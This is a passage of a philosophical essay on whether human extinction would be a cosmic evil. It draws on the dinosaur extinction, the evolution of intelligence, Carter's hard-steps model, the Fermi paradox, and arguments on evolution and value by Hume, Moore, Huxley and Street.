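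Jablonski and David Raup could make that comparison because they studied clams and their relatives, whose shells fossilise well. In 1995 they reported that neither body size nor burrowing affected whether a genus survived, but wide geographic range did. Small size seems to have mattered for some animals and not for others, perhaps because a large clam needs far less food than a large dinosaur. Burrows may have protected land animals from something that clams in the sea never faced. The Purdue team thinks the heat would explain why small animals in burrows or water had better chances, according to LiFO's *Η «κόλαση» μετά τον αστεροειδή*.

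### Bad genes or bad luck

In 1916 opponents of American entry into the First World War wheeled a papier-mâché stegosaurus called Jingo through several cities, as a warning about what happens to creatures with heavy armour and small brains. Moynihan describes how scientists then thought much the same. Many held that lineages age like individuals, and read a stegosaur's plates as a sign of senility. Charles Darwin did not believe that, but he too thought that species mostly lose out to better-adapted competitors. (Stegosaurus was a poor choice of mascot in any case. It died out so long before the impact that *Tyrannosaurus rex* lived closer in time to us than to it.)

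In his 1991 book *Extinction: Bad Genes or Bad Luck?*, Raup described three ways species might die out. In a "field of bullets", species die at random, whatever their traits. In a "fair game", the better-adapted species outlast the others, as Darwin expected. In "wanton extinction", some traits protect a species, but not because they made it better adapted to its normal surroundings.

Random extinction can look selective. Suppose every species has a 75 per cent chance of dying out. A genus with only one species has a 25 per cent chance of surviving, while a genus of ten has a 94 per cent chance, because only one of the ten has to survive. An observer might easily conclude that the large genus had some special strength.

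The same arithmetic suggests that the non-avian dinosaurs did not die out at random. If there had been only 20 species, the chance of losing all of them at random would have been about one in 300. With 50 species, it would have been less than one in a million. They must have shared something that made them more likely to die out, perhaps their size, appetite or lack of shelter.

But the impact still wasn't a fair game, since the same features had served dinosaurs well for more than 100 million years. Some plankton species that can form a tough resting cyst survived, but cysts hadn't evolved as protection against asteroid impacts. Raup leaned towards wanton extinction as the explanation for mass extinctions, and the fossils fit it well. The dinosaurs' genes left them poorly equipped to survive the impact, and the impact itself was bad luck. The asteroid belonged to a rare type that makes up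 about 5 per cent of the meteorites found on Earth, according to LiFO. Strange Matters says that an asteroid of similar size struck somewhere else 30 million years later and did a fraction of the damage.

So the extinction doesn't support the idea that evolution favored mammals over dinosaurs because mammals ranked higher. This is further evidence for Premise 1.

### Whether intelligence would have helped

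Klotz treats mass extinctions as natural experiments. If general intelligence were a good survival strategy, he argues, more intelligent species should have survived more often, and he finds no sign of this in any of the five great extinctions. After the worst of them, 252 million years ago, small and unspecialised animals again did best, and ecosystems took eight or nine million years to recover. He thinks it significant that paleontologists never list intelligence among the traits that helped species survive the asteroid.

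The absence of intelligence from the factors linked to survival is not evidence that it didn't matter, because nobody measured it. Much of the best evidence on survival comes from shellfish, which can't be usefully ranked by intelligence. Researchers can estimate a land animal's brain size from the inside of its skull, but they need a well-preserved skull, and most Cretaceous species are known from teeth and fragments.

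Klotz's examples of clever victims don't help much either. He includes ammonites and the large predatory dinosaurs. Ammonites had an elaborate way of controlling their buoyancy, but that isn't evidence of intelligence. The paleontologist Steve Brusatte, whom Strange Matters cites, says that *T. rex* had a brain about as large for its body as a chimpanzee's, by one rough measure. But it also weighed several tonnes, and hardly any large land animal survived, so its extinction isn't evidence for or against the value of a large brain. A proper test would compare species of similar size, diet, habitat and range that differed in brain size, but no one has nearly enough skulls to do that.

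Some evidence points the other way. In 2021 Christopher Torres and colleagues studied a nearly complete skull of *Ichthyornis*, a toothed seabird from about 70 million years ago that belonged to one of the archaic groups that died out. Living birds have a larger, differently shaped brain with an expanded forebrain, and the team suggested that this difference might help explain why their ancestors survived when other dinosaurs did not. They also found that those ancestors were not unusually small, which counts against the popular explanation that small size helped them survive. The evidence is only suggestive, because the comparison depends heavily on one extinct bird and the bigger forebrain may have had more to do with the senses than with reasoning.

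Intelligence might also help a species survive through the traits already on the list. Klotz himself says that general intelligence let humans settle in deserts, tundra and remote islands, and cope with unfamiliar surroundings. It has given us a very wide range and a very broad diet, traits like those that helped other animals. A study that attributed survival to range and diet could miss that intelligence had helped produce both.

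Klotz concedes that a more advanced intelligence might see an asteroid coming and respond, but he calls this speculative because no species has ever been tested in this way. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres wide, and measurably shortened its orbit around a larger one. Deflecting an asteroid ten kilometres across would be far harder, but no Cretaceous species could have done even what NASA did. Klotz has good grounds for saying that species did not need intelligence to survive the end of the Cretaceous. His stronger claim, that intelligence would have given them no advantage, is still untested.

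### Bodies before brains

Mammals had lived alongside dinosaurs since the Triassic, and none was much larger than a badger. Many mammal species also died out in the extinction, and the survivors lived in a world with hardly any large animals. Strange Matters, reviewing a book by the science writer Riley Black, describes how big dinosaurs had kept forests open by walking through them. Once those dinosaurs were gone, the forests grew denser, and mammals moved into the trees.

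Mammals' brains became smaller relative to their bodies in the first ten million years after the impact, which suggests that mammals did not take over because they were cleverer. Ornella Bertrand and colleagues found this in 2022 by scanning skulls from the period. The brains themselves had not shrunk, but bodies were growing faster than brains. Several groups separately evolved much larger brains later, in the Eocene, mainly through growth in the regions that handle the senses. The team's explanation is that a larger body helped more while there was empty space to fill, and that a larger brain became an advantage once the space was full and competition had increased.

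This agrees with Klotz's suggestion that large brains are useful in the recovery from a crisis rather than during it, except that they seem to have come late even in the recovery. It also undermines the story in which the dinosaurs had to make way for something better. What replaced them at first was a collection of bulky mammals with rather small brains. (Whether intelligence would have evolved anyway, with or without the asteroid, is a separate question.)

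### Was it a cosmic evil?

The impact wronged no one, but that doesn't settle Premise 2, because a natural evil can also be a cosmic one. Most people would probably accept the premise without much thought, though some who have thought about it a great deal do not. Black and Brusatte both call the day of the impact the worst in the planet's history, but Black says elsewhere in her book that it is only a strong contender.

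The writer Leigh Phillips takes the opposite view. According to Strange Matters, he is happy that the extinction led to humans and sees little else in it to judge, because before humans existed, nature was indifferent to the forms it took. Nature as a whole was indifferent, but an animal that can feel is not indifferent to being burned or starved. Birds are dinosaurs, and it would be strange if a chicken could suffer and a *Triceratops* could not. The impact was very likely terrible for an enormous number of animals, whether or not anyone was around to feel sorry for them.

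This suffering may not be enough to make the extinction a cosmic evil. Every animal alive that day was going to die anyway, and many would have starved or been eaten. The impact cut their lives short and gave many of them a worse death. About 135 million years had passed since the previous mass extinction, which is more than 13 million generations if a generation lasted ten years, and the asteroid killed one of them. Someone who thinks that generation's suffering was a cosmic evil should probably think that the ordinary hunger, disease and predation of the other 13 million added up to a far greater one. Some people do accept this, and it isn't a silly view, but it implies that the extinction was not the main evil of the Cretaceous.

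A critic could argue instead that the loss of the species mattered, in addition to the deaths. Strange Matters discusses the philosopher Thom van Dooren, who sees a species as the achievement of countless generations of animals that fed and guarded their young, and as a way of life that disappears when the species does. Moynihan argues that because a species is the product of one particular history, a species lost from Earth is lost from the whole universe for good.

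This is true, and it is part of what makes extinction sad. But a pebble or a sneeze is also the product of one particular history, and nobody minds that it can never be replaced. Losing something irreplaceable is permanent, but that doesn't make it a large loss. The critic needs a further reason to think that *Triceratops* had value apart from the lives of its individual animals, and has to explain why that value wasn't also lost when species evolved into other species. Strange Matters describes feeling, without knowing why, that losing the last *Triceratops* was sadder than losing the one before it.

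Our gratitude for being alive doesn't help us decide whether the extinction was good or bad. A woman whose parents met in hospital after a train crash owes her life to the crash. She can be glad to be alive without thinking that the crash was good or that the other passengers died in a worthy cause. The essayist makes the same point about owing one's existence to the colonisation of the Americas. We find the asteroid impact hard to regret because we would not be here without it, but that doesn't make it good.

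What came afterwards might still matter, for reasons other than gratitude. From the cosmic standpoint, the assessment should include the 66 million years of whales, songbirds and people that followed, as well as the burning forests. Premise 2 could therefore be true in two different ways. For the dinosaurs, *f(w, c)* may fall below the threshold because *w* was low, meaning that what died was not valuable enough for its loss to matter on a cosmic scale, or because *c* includes an aftermath in which life recovered and produced things at least as valuable.

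Both explanations are plausible, and Premise 2 is probably true on one or the other, but they create different problems for the rest of the argument. If the extinction wasn't a cosmic evil because dinosaurs weren't worth enough, then the argument depends on Premise 3's claim that humans aren't worth more. If it wasn't a cosmic evil because of the recovery, then Premise 4 has to include the claim that something equally good would follow human extinction.

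We can test which reason a person is relying on by imagining a larger asteroid that boiled the oceans, killed everything down to the last bacterium, and left the Earth as bare rock to this day. The dinosaurs' fate would be the same, but many people who are untroubled by the real extinction would find this one much harder to accept.

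## How likely it was that human-level intelligence would evolve

Even if no species ranks above another in evolution, humans could be special because they are rare. Perhaps most planets like Earth eventually produce a species with language, mathematics and machines, in which case humans are one of many and Earth might produce another after them. Or perhaps such species hardly ever evolve, and humans are the only one for billions of light years. Whether rarity makes anything more valuable is a separate question. Premise 4 depends partly on how likely such species are to evolve. Life recovered from the end-Cretaceous extinction, but we can infer little from that about what would follow human extinction unless something like humans is likely to evolve again.

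### Replaying the tape

In *Wonderful Life* (1989), Gould imagined rewinding the tape of life to the distant past, erasing everything after that point and letting it run again. *Contrasting effects of historical contingency on phenotypic and genomic trajectories* quotes him as expecting any replay to follow "a pathway radically different from the road actually taken". His main example was the Burgess Shale, a bed of Canadian fossils about 508 million years old. Many of its animals looked like nothing alive today, and Gould thought that nobody who saw them at the time could have picked out the ones whose descendants would flourish. One of the animals was *Pikaia*, a swimmer a few centimetres long that he took for an early relative of the vertebrates. If *Pikaia* and its kin had died out, there might have been no fish, and therefore no humans.

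Simon Conway Morris, a paleontologist whose work on the Burgess Shale Gould celebrated, took nearly the opposite view. In *Life's Solution* (2003) he collected cases of convergence, in which separate lineages evolve the same feature. He thinks that only a few designs work well and that lineages therefore keep evolving them. If he is right, some other animal might have ended up in roughly our position even if *Pikaia* had died out. His later paper *Evolution: like any other science it is predictable* describes convergence even among microbes. Bacteria and archaea, two groups of single-celled organisms, separately evolved rotating tails for swimming.

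Part of the disagreement is about the word "contingent". *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* notes that people use it both for unlikely events and for events that depend on an earlier event but are quite likely once it has happened. Human evolution certainly depended on earlier events, but to show that human-level intelligence was unlikely, Gould also needed to show that few other routes lead to it.

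Eyes are the best case for convergence. Image-forming eyes evolved perhaps 40 times, and the biologist Ernst Mayr concluded that they are not at all improbable. An octopus has a lens and a retina much like ours, though our last common ancestor was probably a tiny worm. But the 40 origins are not fully independent, since all these animals had inherited similar light-sensitive proteins and some of the same genes for building eyes. So eyes are evidently likely to evolve in animals, but not necessarily wherever there is life. Mayr thought high intelligence was less likely to evolve than eyes, because only one species had ever achieved it.

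The usual test cases for intelligence are crows, octopuses and apes. New Caledonian crows make hooks from twigs, and octopuses use tools and solve puzzles. The crows' ancestors separated from ours more than 300 million years ago, and the octopuses' ancestors much earlier, so much of their intelligence must have evolved separately from ours. Apes come closest to humans in ability but are the weakest evidence of such separate evolution, because we and they inherited much of our intelligence from the same ancestors.

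Daniel Mills, Jennifer Macalady, Adam Frank and Jason Wright give such cases more weight in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*. They argue that nearly every ingredient of human technology, including abstraction, a sense of self and passing on learned behaviour, exists in some other lineage. This is good evidence that the ingredients are common, but the combination may still be rare. Most octopuses live alone and die within a year or two, so whatever one works out is lost when it dies. No other animal has built up knowledge over generations on a scale close to ours.

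A large brain also needs a lot of energy. Klotz notes that the human brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's mass and uses about 20 per cent of its energy at rest. An eye is useful to almost any animal that moves about in the light, but a brain like ours is worth the energy only in certain ways of life. This is one reason to expect human-level intelligence to evolve less often than eyes.

### Twelve flasks of bacteria

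Biologists can rerun the evolution of bacteria, though not 500 million years of animal evolution. In 1988 Richard Lenski put the same strain of *E. coli* into 12 flasks of sugar solution. Every day his team moves a hundredth of each culture into fresh solution, where it grows back in between six and seven generations. Every 500 generations they freeze a sample, which they can revive to restart evolution from that point.

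The populations in every flask changed in many of the same ways. After more than 65,000 generations, all were fitter than their ancestor, grew faster and had larger cells, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *If humans never evolved, would Earth still have intelligent life?* (2019). Modern humans have existed for only 7,500 to 10,000 generations.

The major exception involved citrate, which is also in the solution but which *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present. After 15 years, or about 31,500 generations, one population began to feed on it. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) reports that none of the other 11 had done so after 30 years.

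The population that evolved to use citrate might have had one extremely rare mutation that could have occurred in any flask at any time, or its earlier history might have prepared it for the change. Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski tested this in 2008 by reviving cells from many stages of that population's past and letting them evolve again. If only one rare mutation was needed, cells from early stages should have evolved citrate use as often as cells from late ones. In three rounds with more than 3,000 cultures, citrate use re-evolved 17 times, and only in cultures that began from generation 20,000 or later. The team searched more than eight trillion cells of the original ancestor and found none that could use citrate.

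So something that happened in the first 20,000 generations had made this possible, much as Gould would have expected. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* explains that some mutations help only in a cell that already carries certain others, so the order in which mutations occur can determine what evolves later.

Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, dispute this reading. In earlier work with Dustin Van Hofwegen, they put *E. coli* under direct pressure to use citrate and obtained dozens of mutants that could, some within about 100 generations. They attribute the long wait in Lenski's experiment to its conditions. The two results can both be right, since citrate use depended on a fortunate history when sugar was supplied daily, but evolved quickly when citrate was the main food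 left. The chance of an innovation depends on the environment, and this matters for human evolution too.

Lenski's 12 populations of bacteria repeated one another in many ways but not in every way, so the most extreme versions of both positions are wrong. But we can't use the experiment to estimate the odds of intelligence, because the populations began as copies of a single strain and lived in nearly identical flasks for a few decades. Gould's replay would cover hundreds of millions of years of changing climates, predators and continents, and would have to produce something much more complex than the ability to use a new food.

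### Carter's hard steps

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter approached the question using almost no biology. The Sun will keep the Earth habitable for a limited time that depends on nuclear physics, while the time evolution typically needs to produce intelligent observers depends on mutation, selection and luck. These two times have no obvious connection, so we would expect one to be far longer than the other. Yet humans appeared after a large part of the Earth's habitable period had passed.

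Carter reasoned that if intelligence usually evolved in much less time than the Sun allows, we should find ourselves on a young Earth. If it usually takes far longer, it evolves in time on very few planets. Observers exist only on those planets, and on most of them intelligence evolves fairly late. Carter preferred this explanation, which implies that species like ours are very rare.

He attributed the difficulty to a small number of hard steps, each of which would typically take much longer than the time available. Let *T* be the habitable period and *n* the number of hard steps. The chance of completing all of them by time *t* is proportional to *tⁿ*. Among planets that succeed before *T*, the fraction that have succeeded by time *t* is therefore (*t*/*T*)*ⁿ*, and the average time of success is *nT*/(*n* + 1). The expected time left after the last step is

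$$T - \frac{nT}{n+1} = \frac{T}{n+1}$$

On successful planets, the times of the steps are distributed like *n* points dropped at random on a line of length *T*. The points divide the line into *n* + 1 gaps of equal average length, and the last gap is the time that remains after the final step.

Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, takes *T* to be about 6 billion years. With five hard steps, the expected time left is 6/(5 + 1), or 1 billion years. Climate models predict that complex life has roughly that long before the brightening Sun makes the Earth too hot. The steps should also come about a billion years apart. The table applies this to the five candidates that Mills and his co-authors found most popular.

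| Step | Expected date (billions of years after the Earth formed) | Approximate date by which it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Life | 1 | 0.9 |
| Photosynthesis that releases oxygen | 2 | 2.2 |
| Cells with a nucleus | 3 | 2.8 |
| Animals | 4 | 4.0 |
| Humans | 5 | 4.6 |

The fit is less impressive than it looks. In the model, each date typically falls about a billion years from its average, so rather different dates would also have fit. Oxygen-releasing photosynthesis may be a billion years older than the date in the table. And the people who drew up the list of steps already knew the dates.

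The estimated number of hard steps also depends heavily on how long the Earth will stay habitable. Carter first assumed that about 5 billion of its 10 billion habitable years remained, which by the same formula gives only one hard step. Our late arrival is not strong evidence for five steps over one, either. With a single hard step and 6 billion habitable years, intelligence would still evolve in the last billion years on one in six of the planets where it evolved at all.

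*Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* argues that if a catastrophe can undo a step, the planets where intelligence evolves will tend to be those that got through several steps quickly between catastrophes. The steps could then be bunched together, so even spacing would not be a reliable sign of hard steps.

In Carter's formula, a step that takes 100 billion years on average leaves the same expected gap as one that takes 100 trillion, so the gap can't show how hard a hard step is. In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) fitted a statistical model to the dates and concluded that the expected times probably exceed the Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. The dates can support the claim that the times are long but can hardly show how long, so the estimate of many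 orders of magnitude must come mostly from the model's starting assumptions.

### Waiting for oxygen

Carter found it hard to see why intelligence would have evolved so late if it was easy to evolve. Mills and colleagues suggest that the Earth wasn't ready for it sooner. Judging by the highest settlements, people need at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently. The air has reliably held that much for only about the last 400 million years, or about 9 per cent of the Earth's history. An open fire needs about 88 per cent of today's level, and industry as we know it needs fire.

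This changes the result of Carter's calculation. If the window for humans opened 400 million years ago and will close in a billion years, *T* is 1.4 billion years and the time left is 1 billion. Solving for *n* gives 0.4, so the timing gives no reason to think there has been even one hard step since the window opened.

Carter had considered the oxygen problem in 2007. He argued that living things made the oxygen, so waiting for oxygen meant waiting for evolution to take its earlier hard steps. Mills and his co-authors reply that once oxygen-releasing photosynthesis existed, a breathable atmosphere may have been only a matter of time, as some models of the Earth's chemistry suggest. They admit that if the breathable atmosphere was instead a fluke, its arrival would itself be a hard step, though a geological one.

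They must also explain why each supposedly easy step seems to have happened only once. One possibility is that other lineages took the same step and died out. The ancestors of plants acquired photosynthesis by taking in a bacterium over a billion years ago. Biologists long thought this had never happened again, until they recognised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something similar about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, compared with more than half a million species of plants and algae in the older group. If *Paulinella* had lived and died out a billion years earlier, biologists would not know that it had acquired photosynthesis.

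The other possibility is that the first organisms to take a step prevent others from taking it. New life could hardly get started today, because existing microbes would eat it and the oxygen they produced would destroy its raw materials. Neither explanation proves that the steps were easy, and Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted Carter. They propose using telescopes to check for oxygen-rich air on other planets like the Earth. If it is common, the steps that led to it were probably not hard.

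The economist Robin Hanson was not persuaded, and replied in *Life Without Hard Steps?* on Overcoming Bias that a model with roughly three to nine hard steps explains most of what he thinks needs explaining about the history of life. But he accepts that fewer steps would be enough if some of the time was spent waiting for the right conditions, which is a large part of what Mills and his co-authors argued.

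Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, argue that the genetic code and symbolic language were both hard steps. A code is useless until something can read it. Genes carry the instructions for building the machinery that reads them, so the code and its reader had to become established together. They say language poses a similar problem, and that a population can approach such a threshold only along a narrow path from which small disturbances will throw it off. If they are right about language, clever crows and octopuses are weak evidence that anything like us would evolve elsewhere. But they call this a conjecture, and even if a step is difficult in principle, we can't tell from that whether it takes a million years or a trillion.

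### Whether we are alone

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues at Los Alamos where everybody was. *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* (2026) explains why this became known as a paradox. Planets are common, the laws that allowed life here hold everywhere, life appeared early on Earth, and the universe is very large and very old. This suggests that other civilizations must exist, but we see no sign of them.

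Astronomers often estimate how many there should be from the Drake equation:

$$N = R_* \, f_p \, n_e \, f_l \, f_i \, f_c \, L$$

*N* is the number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy. *R*\* is the number of stars that form each year, *f_p* the fraction of them with planets, and *n_e* the number of habitable planets per star with planets. *f_l* is the fraction of those habitable planets on which life appears, *f_i* the fraction of planets with life that develop intelligence, *f_c* the fraction of intelligent species that become detectable, and *L* the number of years they stay detectable. People usually put in their best guess for each factor and multiply.

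Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, show how badly multiplying best guesses can mislead. Suppose nine factors determine the chance of a civilisation arising at a star, and we know only that each lies between 0 and 0.2. Multiplying the best guess for each, 0.1, gives one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it has none is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. But if we repeatedly draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21 per cent of the time. A few low draws can make the product tiny, a possibility that best guesses leave out.

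They then replaced every factor in the real equation with a range. The widest by far was for the origin of life, because nobody knows how the first living things formed. The team gave the rate per habitable planet a median of one and a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. The average *N* came to 27 million, but there was a 52 per cent chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38 per cent chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

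A rough calculation shows where the 38 per cent comes from. With middling values for the other factors, *N* is about 3,000 times *f_l*. The team counts us as alone in the observable universe if *N* is below 10⁻¹⁰, which requires *f_l* to be below about 3 in 10¹⁴. That is 13.5 orders of magnitude, or about a quarter of a standard deviation, below the middle value. A bell curve has 39 per cent of its area below that point. If the standard deviation were 5 orders of magnitude, the chance would fall to about 1 per cent. The argument against best guesses is convincing whatever the numbers, but the 38 per cent depends on how uncertain we assume we are about the origin of life.

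*Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) objects that the calculation ignores the one civilisation we know of. If life arose on only one planet in 10⁶⁰, it would be astonishing to find any in the observable universe, so our own existence should make us doubt such low figures. This considerably weakens the case that we are alone in the observable universe. A defender could reply, following Carter, that we were bound to find ourselves on a planet with life, however rare such planets are. This reply works best if the universe is vastly larger than the part we can see, since someone would then probably exist somewhere even if life were extremely rare.

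Our failure to hear from other civilisations is weaker evidence that we are alone than people tend to assume. Sandberg and colleagues found that detecting no radio signals from nearby stars raises the chance that we are alone in the galaxy by only a few percentage points. The chance rises to 99.6 per cent if we also assume that civilisations would settle the galaxy permanently, since none has reached us, but that is a big assumption. *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (2026) simulates the evolution of life on other planets, allowing for how long civilisations last and how far away they can be detected. Contact is improbable in these simulations even under fairly generous assumptions, so other civilisations could exist without our hearing from them.

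Some people also find the silence ominous because it might mean that the "Great Filter" lies in our future. Hanson coined the term for whatever stops dead matter from turning into civilisations that spread across the stars. If the filter is ahead of us, most species like ours presumably destroy themselves. Sandberg and colleagues find that the silence is only very weak evidence for this, because how often life begins is much more uncertain than anything ahead of us, and if life rarely begins, that alone can easily explain an empty sky.

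For the same reason, our being alone in the universe would not show that intelligence is unlikely to evolve once a planet has animals. We could be alone because life almost never begins, even if most planets with animals eventually produce human-level intelligence. The presence or absence of intelligent life elsewhere is therefore little evidence of what would happen after us on Earth, where life has already begun.

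### Another technological species on Earth

There would be plenty of time for human-level intelligence to evolve again. Life on Earth should be able to keep evolving for at least a few hundred million more years, according to Noema's *The Earth After Humans*, and the climate models that Carter used suggest about a billion. Humans took 66 million years to evolve from the small mammals that survived the asteroid.

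Evolution sometimes repeats itself after an extinction. A Big Think article based on an interview with the philosopher Toby Ord considers whether something human-like could evolve again, and describes sea turtles that independently evolved traits for grazing on seagrass several times. On Aldabra, an atoll in the Indian Ocean, rising seas wiped out a flightless rail, and flying rails of the same species later settled there and also lost their flight. But this was possible because the flying rails had survived elsewhere and could reach the atoll. No living species is as closely related to humans as those flying rails were to the flightless ones.

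If humans died out, the nearest candidates to evolve similar intelligence would be chimpanzees and bonobos, if they survived. Scientific American's *Who Might Replace Us?* reports the writer Alan Weisman's case for baboons, which adapted to the African savanna as our ancestors did. The article says baboons have the largest brains of any primate except humans, but chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans all have larger ones. Nobody can test such guesses. In Live Science's *When humans are gone, what animals might evolve to have our smarts*, the ecologist Martha Reiskind says that biologists are pretty good at short-term predictions, such as that a warming world will favour species that tolerate drought. Predicting a new technological species would mean looking much further ahead.

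Any estimate of how likely human-level intelligence was to evolve depends heavily on why it has appeared only once. Mills and colleagues suggest that humans may have "pulled up the ladder" by taking over the niche and driving out rivals, perhaps including the Neanderthals. If so, human extinction would reopen the niche to other species, unless whatever killed us, such as a population of machines, occupied it.

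But humans can't have stopped earlier species from evolving human-level intelligence. The air has held enough oxygen for creatures like us for about 400 million years, and large animals have lived on land for most of that time. The dinosaurs alone had more than 150 million years without competition from humans. The astrobiologist Charles Lineweaver has made a similar point about Australia and South America, which were cut off for tens of millions of years and had plenty of mammals but produced no technological species.

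Mills and colleagues raise the possibility that an earlier industrial species existed and that we have missed it, because its traces would be hard to tell from natural ones after so long. An earlier species would make a repeat more likely, but there is no evidence of one. That leaves one known success in 400 million years. The true rate could be far lower, because we could only have asked the question on a planet with at least one success. We therefore can't infer that a billion more years would bring two or three.

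Even a later species as clever as we are might not become technological, because humans would already have taken the easiest coal, oil and metal ores. Some of the metal would remain in our ruins, though, and more coal would form given enough time.

The odds of human-level intelligence evolving again also depend on what else died with us. If an engineered virus killed every human but no other apes, evolution would start from animals that already use tools and learn from one another. If the same catastrophe killed everything larger than an insect, evolution would have to start much further back, and might not produce such intelligence before the Sun made the Earth too hot.

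## What could make one species worth more than another

Premises 1 and 3 together imply that all species are worth exactly the same, though their defenders may intend only to refuse to rank them. For example, evolution doesn't rank either humans or the guinea worm, a parasite that grows to about a metre long under people's skin, above the other. By Premise 3, neither has greater worth, so the two must be worth the same. The same argument applies to every other pair of species.

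Saying that all species have equal worth is a value judgement, just as ranking them is. Health workers have spent four decades trying to wipe out the guinea worm, and have cut human cases from about 3.5 million a year to a handful. Hardly anyone thinks the worm's extinction would be a serious loss to weigh against the human suffering it would prevent. Someone could still believe that all species have equal worth, but they would need a reason from outside evolutionary biology.

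### Is and ought

The Scottish philosopher David Hume remarked in the third book of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740) that writers on morality describe what is the case, then switch without warning to what ought to be. He asked how the second could follow from the first, which seemed to him "altogether inconceivable". Logic alone can't derive a value from a set of facts that contains no values.

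So nobody can show that humans are worth no more than other species just by citing facts about descent and extinction. The four-premise argument doesn't quite make this mistake, because Premise 3 openly connects those facts to worth. But Premise 3 needs its own support. It would be true if evolutionary rank were the only thing that could make one species worth more than another, but that is a claim about value, and an odd one. Chemistry provides no ranking of paintings, yet nobody infers from this that all paintings are equally good.

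Some philosophers think a few facts imply obligations. John Searle argued in 1964 that if a man has promised to pay five dollars, it follows that he ought to pay. Even if Searle was right about promises, the absence of an evolutionary ranking is not like a promise, so his argument doesn't show that it creates any obligation.

Herbert Spencer, who coined "survival of the fittest", tied value to evolution more directly. He wrote in 1879 that the conduct we call good is the more evolved conduct. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore objected that we can always ask whether more evolved conduct is good. If "good" simply meant "more evolved", this question would be as empty as asking whether more evolved conduct is more evolved. Moore also noticed that Spencer sometimes seemed to value evolution because it led to more pleasure, which would make pleasure the real standard.

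Moore's argument doesn't rule out, as he hoped it would, that goodness is some natural property, even though the words differ in meaning. Whether water was H₂O was also once a real question, and water is H₂O. But this doesn't rescue Premise 3, because if worth were the same thing as evolutionary rank, and no such rank existed, then nothing would have any worth, including a life free of pain.

### Huxley against the cosmic process

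The biologist T. H. Huxley had defended Darwin so fiercely that people called him Darwin's bulldog. In an 1893 lecture at Oxford, he told his audience not to take evolution as a moral guide. In *Man's Place in the Cosmos*, a review from the same year, Seth thought this looked rather like a recantation.

Huxley agreed that evolution might explain how people came to have moral feelings. But immoral feelings evolved too, so a thief follows nature just as much as a philanthropist does. He suspected that the word "fittest" had confused people because it sounds like "best". If the northern hemisphere grew cold again, he said, the fittest plants might be lichens and the microscopic organisms that turn snow red. He concluded that societies make moral progress by combating the "cosmic process", his name for the struggle for existence. (Huxley's "cosmic" refers to how nature works, and has nothing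 to do with the cosmic standpoint.)

Spencer and the critic Leslie Stephen both objected in print that year. In 1898 the American philosopher John Dewey used the lecture as the starting point for his own *Evolution and Ethics*. Dewey thought Huxley had separated ethics from nature too sharply, since people who restrain the struggle for existence are themselves part of nature. He was surely right, but this doesn't help anyone who wants to derive values from evolution, because if kindness and cruelty are both natural, we can't tell which is better by asking which is natural.

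Huxley's point also counts against the opposite inference, that whatever outcompetes us deserves to replace us. Brown tree snakes reached the Pacific island of Guam around the end of the Second World War and wiped out most of its native forest birds, but nobody thinks this gave the snakes a better claim to the island. If machines outcompeted humans, it would show only that they were better at competing. Other arguments for letting machines replace us appeal to what the machines would be like, and need a separate answer.

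### Whether evolution discredits the belief in human worth

A defender of Premise 3 can make a better argument. Most people who think that humans matter more than other animals rely on a strong feeling that this is so. That feeling is poor evidence, because natural selection would have given it to us whether or not it was true, since our ancestors did better when they cared about one another. This argument doesn't derive an *ought* from an *is*, because it only removes a reason for a belief, much as learning that a thermometer has been stuck at 20 degrees all week removes your reason for thinking that the room is at 20 degrees.

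Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) gives the best-known argument of this kind. It challenges realism about value, the view that some things are good or bad independently of all our evaluative attitudes, including desires, feelings of approval and considered judgements. Street lists judgements that people make almost everywhere, such as that we owe more to our own children than to strangers, and asks why we don't make the opposite ones. Creatures that felt they should attack their offspring would leave few descendants, so the tendency would soon die out.

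Street thinks that selection influenced our moral opinions indirectly. It shaped simpler tendencies, like the one that moves a bird to feed its chicks, and these influenced the opinions we formed once we could reflect. If we had evolved more like lions, men might have felt a strong urge to kill other men's children, and our considered moral opinions would probably be different too.

A realist has to explain how this history relates to the truth about value. One answer is that the two are unrelated. In that case, Street says, selection has pushed our value judgements around as wind and tide push a boat trying to reach Bermuda, and it would take extraordinary luck for them to be true. Careful thought wouldn't correct them, since we can only test some of them against others, and the same forces shaped them all.

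The realist's other answer is that selection favoured ancestors who could perceive the truth about value. Street calls this the tracking account and thinks it is bad science. A simpler explanation is that certain judgements led our ancestors to behave in ways that left more descendants. Parents who believed they should look after their children did so, which helped the children survive whether or not the belief was true. This explanation also accounts for tendencies that many of us now reject, such as caring less about outsiders. And it is hard to see how failing to notice a moral truth could have harmed an animal in the way that failing to notice a predator could.

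One of Street's examples is the judgement that killing humans is much more serious than killing plants or other animals, so Street seems to support Premise 3.

But even if the debunking works, it doesn't establish Premise 3, which requires that humans are not worth more than other species. If we lose our reason for believing that they are worth more, we should be unsure whether they are.

### Whether suffering would still be bad

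The debunking argument also undermines much more than its users usually want. Selection explains our belief that pain is bad at least as well as it explains our belief that humans matter, because an animal that enjoyed being injured wouldn't have survived long. If an evolutionary explanation discredits the belief that humans matter, it seems to discredit the belief that pain is bad too, and then we can't even say that human extinction would be bad for humans.

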